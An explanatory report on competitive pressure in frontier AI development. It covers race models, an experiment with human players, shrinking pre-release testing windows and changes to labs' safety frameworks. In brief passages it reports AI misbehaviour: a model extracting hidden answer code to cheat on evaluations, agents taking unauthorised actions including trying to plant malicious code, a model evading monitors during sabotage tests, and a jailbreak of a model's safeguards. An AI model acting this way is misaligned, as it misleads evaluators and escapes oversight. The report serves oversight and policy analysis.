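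Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect rapid progress tend to see a race as more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built. The United States increased its spending enormously and later carried out the first test, although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The country was also at war by then, which gave it another reason to hurry.

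If the suggestion is right, a lab may cut its testing just because it comes to believe that whoever is slightly ahead now will stay ahead, even if its view of any rival's ability hasn't changed. The paper warns that unfounded hype could add risk in this way. Its example from 2023 was excitement over language models when experts thought transformative AI was decades away. That example is no longer convincing, but an exaggerated belief could still have this effect.

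A larger lead isn't always safer either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 2021 work by Stafford and co-authors, a larger lead raised the risk when the rivals were very hostile. Under the D/e rule, by contrast, the leader always responds to a larger lead with more safety, up to the maximum.

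### When rivals can respond to each other

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. If the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Racing" means going at full speed, and "pacing" means staying level with safety research.

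A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. The result depends on the "effective hazard" h, a single number that summarizes how dangerous racing is:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because racing is more profitable even when both do it.
- If h lies between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm's best choice depends on what the other will do.
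- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In the paper's example h is 0.9, so both firms would be better off if both paced. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a slight lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. That small difference is enough to keep the race going.

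In this model, a firm has more reason to slow down if it comes to believe AI is more dangerous, and more reason to race if it comes to believe capability is more profitable. Faster safety research also gives the firm more reason to keep capability level with safety, because racing then adds less extra growth.

Secrecy about internal models makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's new capability only when the rival deploys a model. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lead before anyone responds. When risk is moderate, firms may keep to a slow pace only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough.

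*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If detection is slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if it knew the other had. The paper opens with a real example from January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

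Quicker detection does not always help in this second model. If firms only moderately trust each other's good sense, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Still, knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how strong it is, so a government that wants to calm a race might do better to verify pauses than to publish detailed rankings of the labs.

### People playing the race

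In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

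A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 points, and two who always chose Unsafe about 27. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 5.

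The experiment supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered beforehand. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the middle case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which each side races because the other does.

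The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only in the analysis that also accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han say their analysis cannot isolate causes. They also gave every player a rival, so they could not test whether competition itself makes people less careful. Unlike the players, a lab's leaders have months to decide and must answer to boards, customers and courts.

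In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and versions of it for three to five players. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play reacted differently to risk, to rivals' moves and to their own position. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race, and changing the game's format could change their choices. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human players, at least for now.

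### How long to test: an illustration

A lab with a finished model has to decide how many more weeks to test it. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show what this choice depends on. Suppose the chance of serious harm is p0 if the lab releases the model untested, and t weeks of testing and repair reduce it to p0·exp(−kt). The number k measures how quickly the work removes risk. The harm would cost H, and each week of delay costs c. The lab's total expected cost is then

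p0·H·exp(−kt) + c·t.

Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as it removes more expected harm than it costs. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

t = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·H/c)

With k = 0.5, p0 = 0.2, H = 100 and c = 2, this gives (1/0.5)·ln(5), or about 3.2 weeks. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

| Change | Best testing time | Risk left at release |
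| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.2 weeks | 4% |
| Delay costs twice as much | 1.8 weeks | 8% |
| Delay costs twice as much and the harm is twice as large | 3.2 weeks | 4% |
| Testing removes risk twice as fast | 2.3 weeks | 2% |
| The lab bears half of the harm | 1.8 weeks | 8% |
| The lab bears a quarter of the harm | 0.4 weeks | 16% |

Fast progress can lengthen or shorten testing because it can raise both the possible harm, H, and the loss from delay, c. A lab that finds its own model stronger than expected may raise its estimate of the possible harm or the starting risk, and so test for longer. A lab that thinks a rival is about to release something better will expect to lose more by waiting, and so test for less time. Each week of delay also takes up a larger share of a model's useful life if the model will be out of date in three months rather than a year. If H and c both double, the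 best testing time stays the same, but the expected harm doubles.

Better testing tools can make the review window shorter and the release safer, as when k doubles in the table. But if the usual tests reveal less about a new kind of model, k falls. At k = 0.25 the best review time rises to about 3.7 weeks, and at k = 0.1 it drops to zero, because testing no longer removes enough risk to justify the delay. Releasing the model immediately could still be a terrible decision, because the formula gives the best release date only for a lab that has already decided to release.

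It also assumes that the lab knows all four numbers. In practice, c depends on a guess about a rival's plans, and H on a guess about a disaster that has never happened. The lab will probably learn quickly whether its guess about c was wrong, because the rival either launches or doesn't, but it may never learn whether its guess about H was. Managers could therefore come to trust their estimates of the cost of delay more than their estimates of harm, even if they don't mean to neglect safety.

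### When others bear most of the harm

The last two rows of the table assume that some of the harm falls on people outside the lab. If the lab bears only a fraction f of the harm, f·H replaces H in the formula. Halving f shortens the best testing time by about 1.4 weeks, the same as doubling the cost of delay. At f = 0.2 or below, a purely self-interested lab does not test at all. The best testing time for society is still 3.2 weeks if delay costs society the same 2 a week.

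Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but each lab considers only its own share of the loss. In the main example, racing labs reach the more advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that bound all three labs and served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

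Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates of the real risk. The paper's more useful result is that the labs' small share of the harm cannot explain such a fast race by itself, so the desire to win the commercial prize must explain most of it. But this result also depends on the assumed speed, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the extra risk on average, down from 65%.

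In Gan's race model, slowing down does not always make labs safer. Each step to a stronger AI model adds risk, and so does each month that a dangerous one is in use. If safety researchers learn little during a slowdown, it mainly adds months of exposure. A delay is therefore worth much more if the lab uses it for safety work.

Waiting is valuable when the future is uncertain because a decision-maker can learn more before doing something irreversible, so standard investment theory predicts that extreme uncertainty leads to delay. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that the United States and China are instead accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a game of pre-emption, in which a player who waits risks letting the other move first.

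In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the market is large enough, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. AGI means AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it had left the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

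### Where the assumptions fail

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, but at present several labs sell models of similar ability, and a company that comes second can still earn billions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the first country's advantage from none to winner-takes-all and concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, governments can only pause completely or race with a 15% chance of catastrophe. A smaller advantage for the winner should reduce the pressure to race, but if the losers deploy their models too, their mistakes can also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides affect the risk, the danger increased, partly because each side benefited less from its own caution.

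Safety work can also help a lab compete, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and safeguards built for one model can save time on the next. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. In UChicago Harris's account of the work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then put more into both safety and speed. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce safety in some markets. The conflict between safety and speed remains strongest just before a launch, when another week of testing delays the release by a week.

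In all these models, each lab or state acts as a single decision-maker. In practice, a lab's sales team may know most about the competition and its safety staff most about the AI system. An executive has to weigh advice from both, and each group may have reason to exaggerate. The problem of shared harm can also arise inside a company, for example if a manager earns a bonus for an early launch but would bear only a tiny part of the harm from an accident. A lab can then make a hasty decision even if a careful review would be in its own interest.

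Concern for reputation can give developers a reason to take precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that a developer skipped its precautions and refuse to buy its product. For example, if an unsafe developer works one and a half times as fast as a safe rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. But if the chance of discovery is more than one in six, its expected share falls below 50%. This calculation ignores the cost of precautions and assumes that customers can recognise unsafe work and care about it. Reputation probably protects people better against visible failures than against rare disasters.

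A rule that applies to every lab can let each one delay without losing its place. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model, one firm's credible promise to slow down should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan is less optimistic about one lab acting alone. When one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and most of the benefit of a common rule is lost.

The effect of regulation also depends on the kind of rule. Gan argues that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because its audits can make labs more careful but don't reduce what each lab gains from speed. In the model, immediate publication of every lab's research findings would work better, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would also read what they publish.

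## How competition changes the time spent testing a model

A lab's executives usually choose a launch date, and the testers get whatever time is left once the model is ready. Competition can therefore shorten testing by bringing the launch date forward, even if nobody decides to test less. The race models instead assume that a lab chooses how careful to be.

### How a rival's launch can shorten a review

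When executives see a rival's model top the leaderboards, or fear that it will take their users, they move staff and computing power to the threatened product and set a launch date or bring one forward. Sales teams, customers and event planners prepare for that date, which makes it hard to change. The training team keeps improving the model for as long as it can. The finished model can only be tested after that, so most of the time cut from the schedule comes out of testing.

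Suppose a lab plans to finish training a model on day 40 and launch it on day 60. If it moves the launch to day 50 and training still ends on day 40, the schedule shrinks by a sixth but the review window shrinks by half. Outside testers may lose more than half their testing time, because they still need time to set up their access and the lab still needs time to act on what they find.

### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

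OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google responded with a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Google Search (Goldman, 2025). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine the next day.

Microsoft defended early release as a way of testing. "You have to get it out and test it with people," Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios that month, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He had a point, since no lab can imitate millions of users. Within two weeks Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot had threatened users and declared its love for them in long ones. Those failures were embarrassing but easy to correct.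 Testing by early release would be much riskier with a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, according to the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI launched GPT-4 under that name on 14 March 2023. By then, the public had already been using an early version through Bing's chatbot for five weeks, yet people often cite the full six months or so as the standard from which later testing declined.

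### The GPT-4o test of 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. That July, the Washington Post cited three people familiar with the matter in reporting that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework, and testers completed the framework's evaluations in a single week despite complaints from staff.

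A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed much of this. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem and agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that his team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

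The fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its date without having to release the new version. But it would have helped only if the testers found the problem within the week.

GPT-4o also received scrutiny outside that week. Red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had access to successive versions from early March, about two and a half months before the launch. Their work continued until late June, so some of it came too late to affect the decision to launch.

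None of the people quoted in the article blamed a particular rival for the launch date. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, but this is only circumstantial evidence that it wanted to launch before Google.

### The o3 report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. "It's reckless," one current tester said (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

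The model was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released five days later. The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They also questioned the company's testing methods. OpenAI had committed to special tests for misuse, such as training a model further on specialist data to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but it had done this only with older, weaker models. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

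Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also argued that automated tests had made its work more efficient.

Faster tests can make up for some of the time lost to a shorter review, but automation mainly speeds up tests that someone has already designed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. They can often identify only obvious weaknesses. Routine tests also miss some faults, such as the excessive flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

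Automated results can also be hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR would not learn which rule to use by running the same tasks more often, so someone has to study the attempts and design better tasks.

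At least one outside group had more than a few days to test o3. OpenAI said METR worked on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, for 15 days, while METR said three weeks. The Financial Times's sources may have worked on other tests or other models. METR still called its time relatively short. It had tried o3 only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps, and it expected better scores with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the Safety Advisory Group concluded neither model reached the "High" threshold in any category.

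### "Code red" after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it topped industry leaderboards. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay projects such as advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Four days later The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the launch of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th, according to Sun (2025). The model came out on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

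Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that business customers such as Shopify and Zoom had been trying the model for several weeks, so a version must have existed before the memo.

Both accounts could be true, because a company with a nearly finished model can still bring its launch forward by a week or two. The memo is good evidence that competition changed OpenAI's priorities, and The Verge's anonymous sources are weaker evidence that it changed the launch date. The customers' weeks of use provide little evidence about safety, since they were mainly checking whether the model was useful. Nobody in these reports said how long the safety tests took or claimed that OpenAI had cut them, so it would be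 a guess to conclude that competition shortened the safety review.

Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, and OpenAI expected to end the code red in January.

### Late system cards

A lab in a hurry can also release a model before finishing its safety documents. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card about three weeks later, when it extended the product to more users. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had done its safety tests before the first release.

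Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model yet. It labelled this version "experimental", although anyone could use it. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that the model still had no model card, although Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for all major new models. A Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before its release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Google published a short model card in mid-April.

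In both cases the company said that only the paperwork was late. That may be true, but outsiders could not check it while people were already using the product.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. Over the following weeks, it corrected results from a health test it had set up wrongly and expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. Listing the changes publicly is good practice, but the list also shows that a card published on release day may contain errors that the developer would have caught with more time.

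### What outside testers get

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send a model prompts and read its responses. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data and the ability to train it further, and white-box access gives testers everything. A lab may also supply a version without safeguards or let testers read the model's raw reasoning. Both are valuable, but Charnock and colleagues still count them as black-box access.

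Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, outsiders rarely get access to a model more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

The table gives examples from models whose details are public. AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) and CAISI (the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation) are government bodies. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks. Many of the testing times come from miclchen, who used an AI model to collect them and then spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong. Others come from METR, OpenAI, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* and Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK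 Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

| Model | Tester and time | Access | What the tester could not do or left out | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR, three weeks | Model and raw reasoning, from four weeks before release | Did not assess alignment or misuse | METR, miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, 8 days | Two checkpoints | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | AISI, not stated | Model and safeguards | Could not verify the final safeguards | Transformer |
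| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR, not stated | Final model, a version without guardrails, and raw reasoning | Could not measure the time horizon reliably | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | AISI, "limited" time | Model and raw reasoning | Could not complete tests of how well monitors can watch the model during long tasks | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo, less than a week each | Early version (AISI) | Not stated | Charnock and colleagues, miclchen |
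| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI, 8 days; CAISI, one week | Not stated | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI, 3 working days; CAISI, one week; Apollo, not stated | Two checkpoints (Apollo) | Apollo gave no formal assessment, because new experiments would have taken too long | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | METR, a "limited time window" in March | Early version | Reached the limits of its test method | The Decoder |
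| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | AISI, none before release | None | Could not test the model before release | Ticong |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Unnamed groups, "a number of weeks" | Black-box | Not stated | miclchen |

Google's entry is old because the company discloses little. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments but does not name the testers.

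Published testing times have both risen and fallen. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, two to three weeks with o3 in April, three weeks with GPT-5 in August, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. Of these, only METR's access to GPT-5 came close to the European standard.

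The number of days can also overstate how much access testers get. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they now had days where they used to have weeks. Researchers often have to share one connection with a cap on its use, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. Tests have also become more expensive. One company found that building a harder cybersecurity test would require buying secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

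Late changes to a model or its safeguards cause a different problem, because testers cannot check them until they are ready. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own tests, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, though this was probably the test that mattered most for the release.

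Testers who run out of time before a launch cannot always finish their tests afterward. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, several independent groups found that its safeguards refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Some groups also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep a copy for 30 days.

The companies also influence what testers can publish. Outside testers of OpenAI's models sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews their reports before publication, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results. METR writes that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report changed none of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private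 information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Public complaints about short testing windows may therefore understate the problem.

More testing time before launch would still leave some risks. METR warns that a future model might learn to hide bad behaviour from the lab's monitors, and that outsiders could check for this only with deep access to the lab's internal systems. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wants outside testing to begin during training, because a dangerous model could already do harm at that stage.

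### How much competition explains

The evidence that outside testers often get little time is much stronger than the evidence that competition is the reason. The best evidence of motive is the Financial Times report on o3, whose sources named the rivals OpenAI wanted to match. But the sources were anonymous, and testers may know how long they had but not why executives chose the release date. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside critics inferred the motive. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that companies unable to keep their reporting promises were "releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush".

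Google's release of Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 did not delay the start of testing for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although the labs may have expected the release. AISI began its eight days with Opus 4.5 on 13 November, and METR received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November. OpenAI gave METR an unusually long window to test GPT-5 only four months after the o3 report, when OpenAI had at least as many competitors. The criticism may have had some effect, or OpenAI may have had the model ready earlier.

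Constant race pressure would be harder to detect than a reaction to one launch. If labs always expect a rival to release something soon, they may keep every review short, and comparing reviews in the weeks before and after a particular launch would show no change.

Labs also release models more often than they did in 2023, and a small update needs less testing than a new kind of model. Frequent releases limit how long testers can spend on each model. A group that spent four weeks on each of 12 models a year would have four weeks left for other work, including designing better tests. Competition may be part of the reason labs release models so often, but even a lab without rivals might prefer small, regular updates.

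Security concerns can also limit outside testers' access to a model. A few weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a person rejected it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber tests. Ticong notes that the company had let AISI test Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could use that model, so the restriction to American users does not by itself explain the change. There is also no evidence that Anthropic was trying to save time. METR did test Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same model, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings on automated AI research agreed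 with its own.

To show that a rival's launch shortened a particular model's testing, an investigator would need the original launch date, the day the final version was ready, the day testing ended, and the reasons for any change of plan. OpenAI's preparedness staff gave reporters part of that history for GPT-4o, but labs rarely publish it.

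## Safety rules that change when progress speeds up

Competition can change what a lab requires of a model as well as how long the lab tests it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if it could not make its next models safe enough, partly because competitors might continue. But both companies' frameworks, and Google's, also have rules that become stricter when AI improves faster.

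### From a test result to a release

Once evidence suggests that a model has reached a capability threshold, the lab must add the required safeguards, and someone senior must accept the remaining risk. Exceptions sometimes let the lab do less.

GPT-6 Astra went through this process in August and September 2026. OpenAI rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. This uncertainty was enough for the company to tighten security and pause any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

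Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In a test that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave only selected testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities and added monitors that can stop a task. The company judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and released the model on 3 September.

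OpenAI has not defined "sufficiently" with a number. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that without a stated level of assurance, the framework isn't "much of a commitment". A refusal rate of 91.5% could pass or fail, depending on who judges it. OpenAI's internal monitors had also become a less reliable safeguard. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade them when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

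The 2025 framework had a stricter rule for Critical models. OpenAI was to halt their development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it described new controls in a series of posts, continued some smaller-scale work on Astra and released the model under the existing framework. OpenAI could argue that the posts specified the standard, since the framework does not prescribe a form. But it wrote that standard while preparing a particular model for release, when it already had some of the results.

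### What a rival's model can change

OpenAI's competitor clause covers rival models at the High or Critical level. If OpenAI uses the clause, it must share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger than the rival's. The clause does not specify who may invoke it, but the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions under the framework, so one of them would presumably decide, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

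OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When its advisory group reviews any deployment, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce this separately, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause when it released Astra. It has probably never used the clause, since doing so requires an announcement and none is known.

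Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, ordinary reviews can take rivals' safeguards into account. If a similar public model has weaker protection against misuse, reviewers may conclude that releasing Google's model adds little risk. Google may also accept weaker security against theft if it at least matches the security of comparable models. An internal governance body makes the decision, and Google does not have to disclose when a rival's conduct affected it, so outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

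A rival's release generally doesn't change the thresholds themselves, so a model can still count as dangerous even if competitors already sell the same ability. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, and Google compares dangerous help to what would be possible without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons uses the best models of 2023 as an example baseline.

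METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such policies, which don't all work the same way. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a Meta model could drop out of that category if a rival had an equally capable one. In August 2025, xAI instead set a numerical limit, requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects. That limit doesn't depend on rivals' models, though xAI can change it.

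### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set required protections for each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception that let it lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

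Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new system avoided binding the company in advance, or "tying" it "to the mast". In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for, so the company changed its rule because of a forecast.

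People disagree about how firm the old promise was. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant points out that an earlier description of such commitments also discussed escape clauses. Another agrees but quotes a passage from the same description, under which a lab would delay a model "if needed" until safeguards were ready, and finds it strange to read in an unstated exception for when other labs don't delay.

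Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model above its threshold for automated AI research. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match their safety and to delay until it can. If only one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell which of these situations it is in.

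| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
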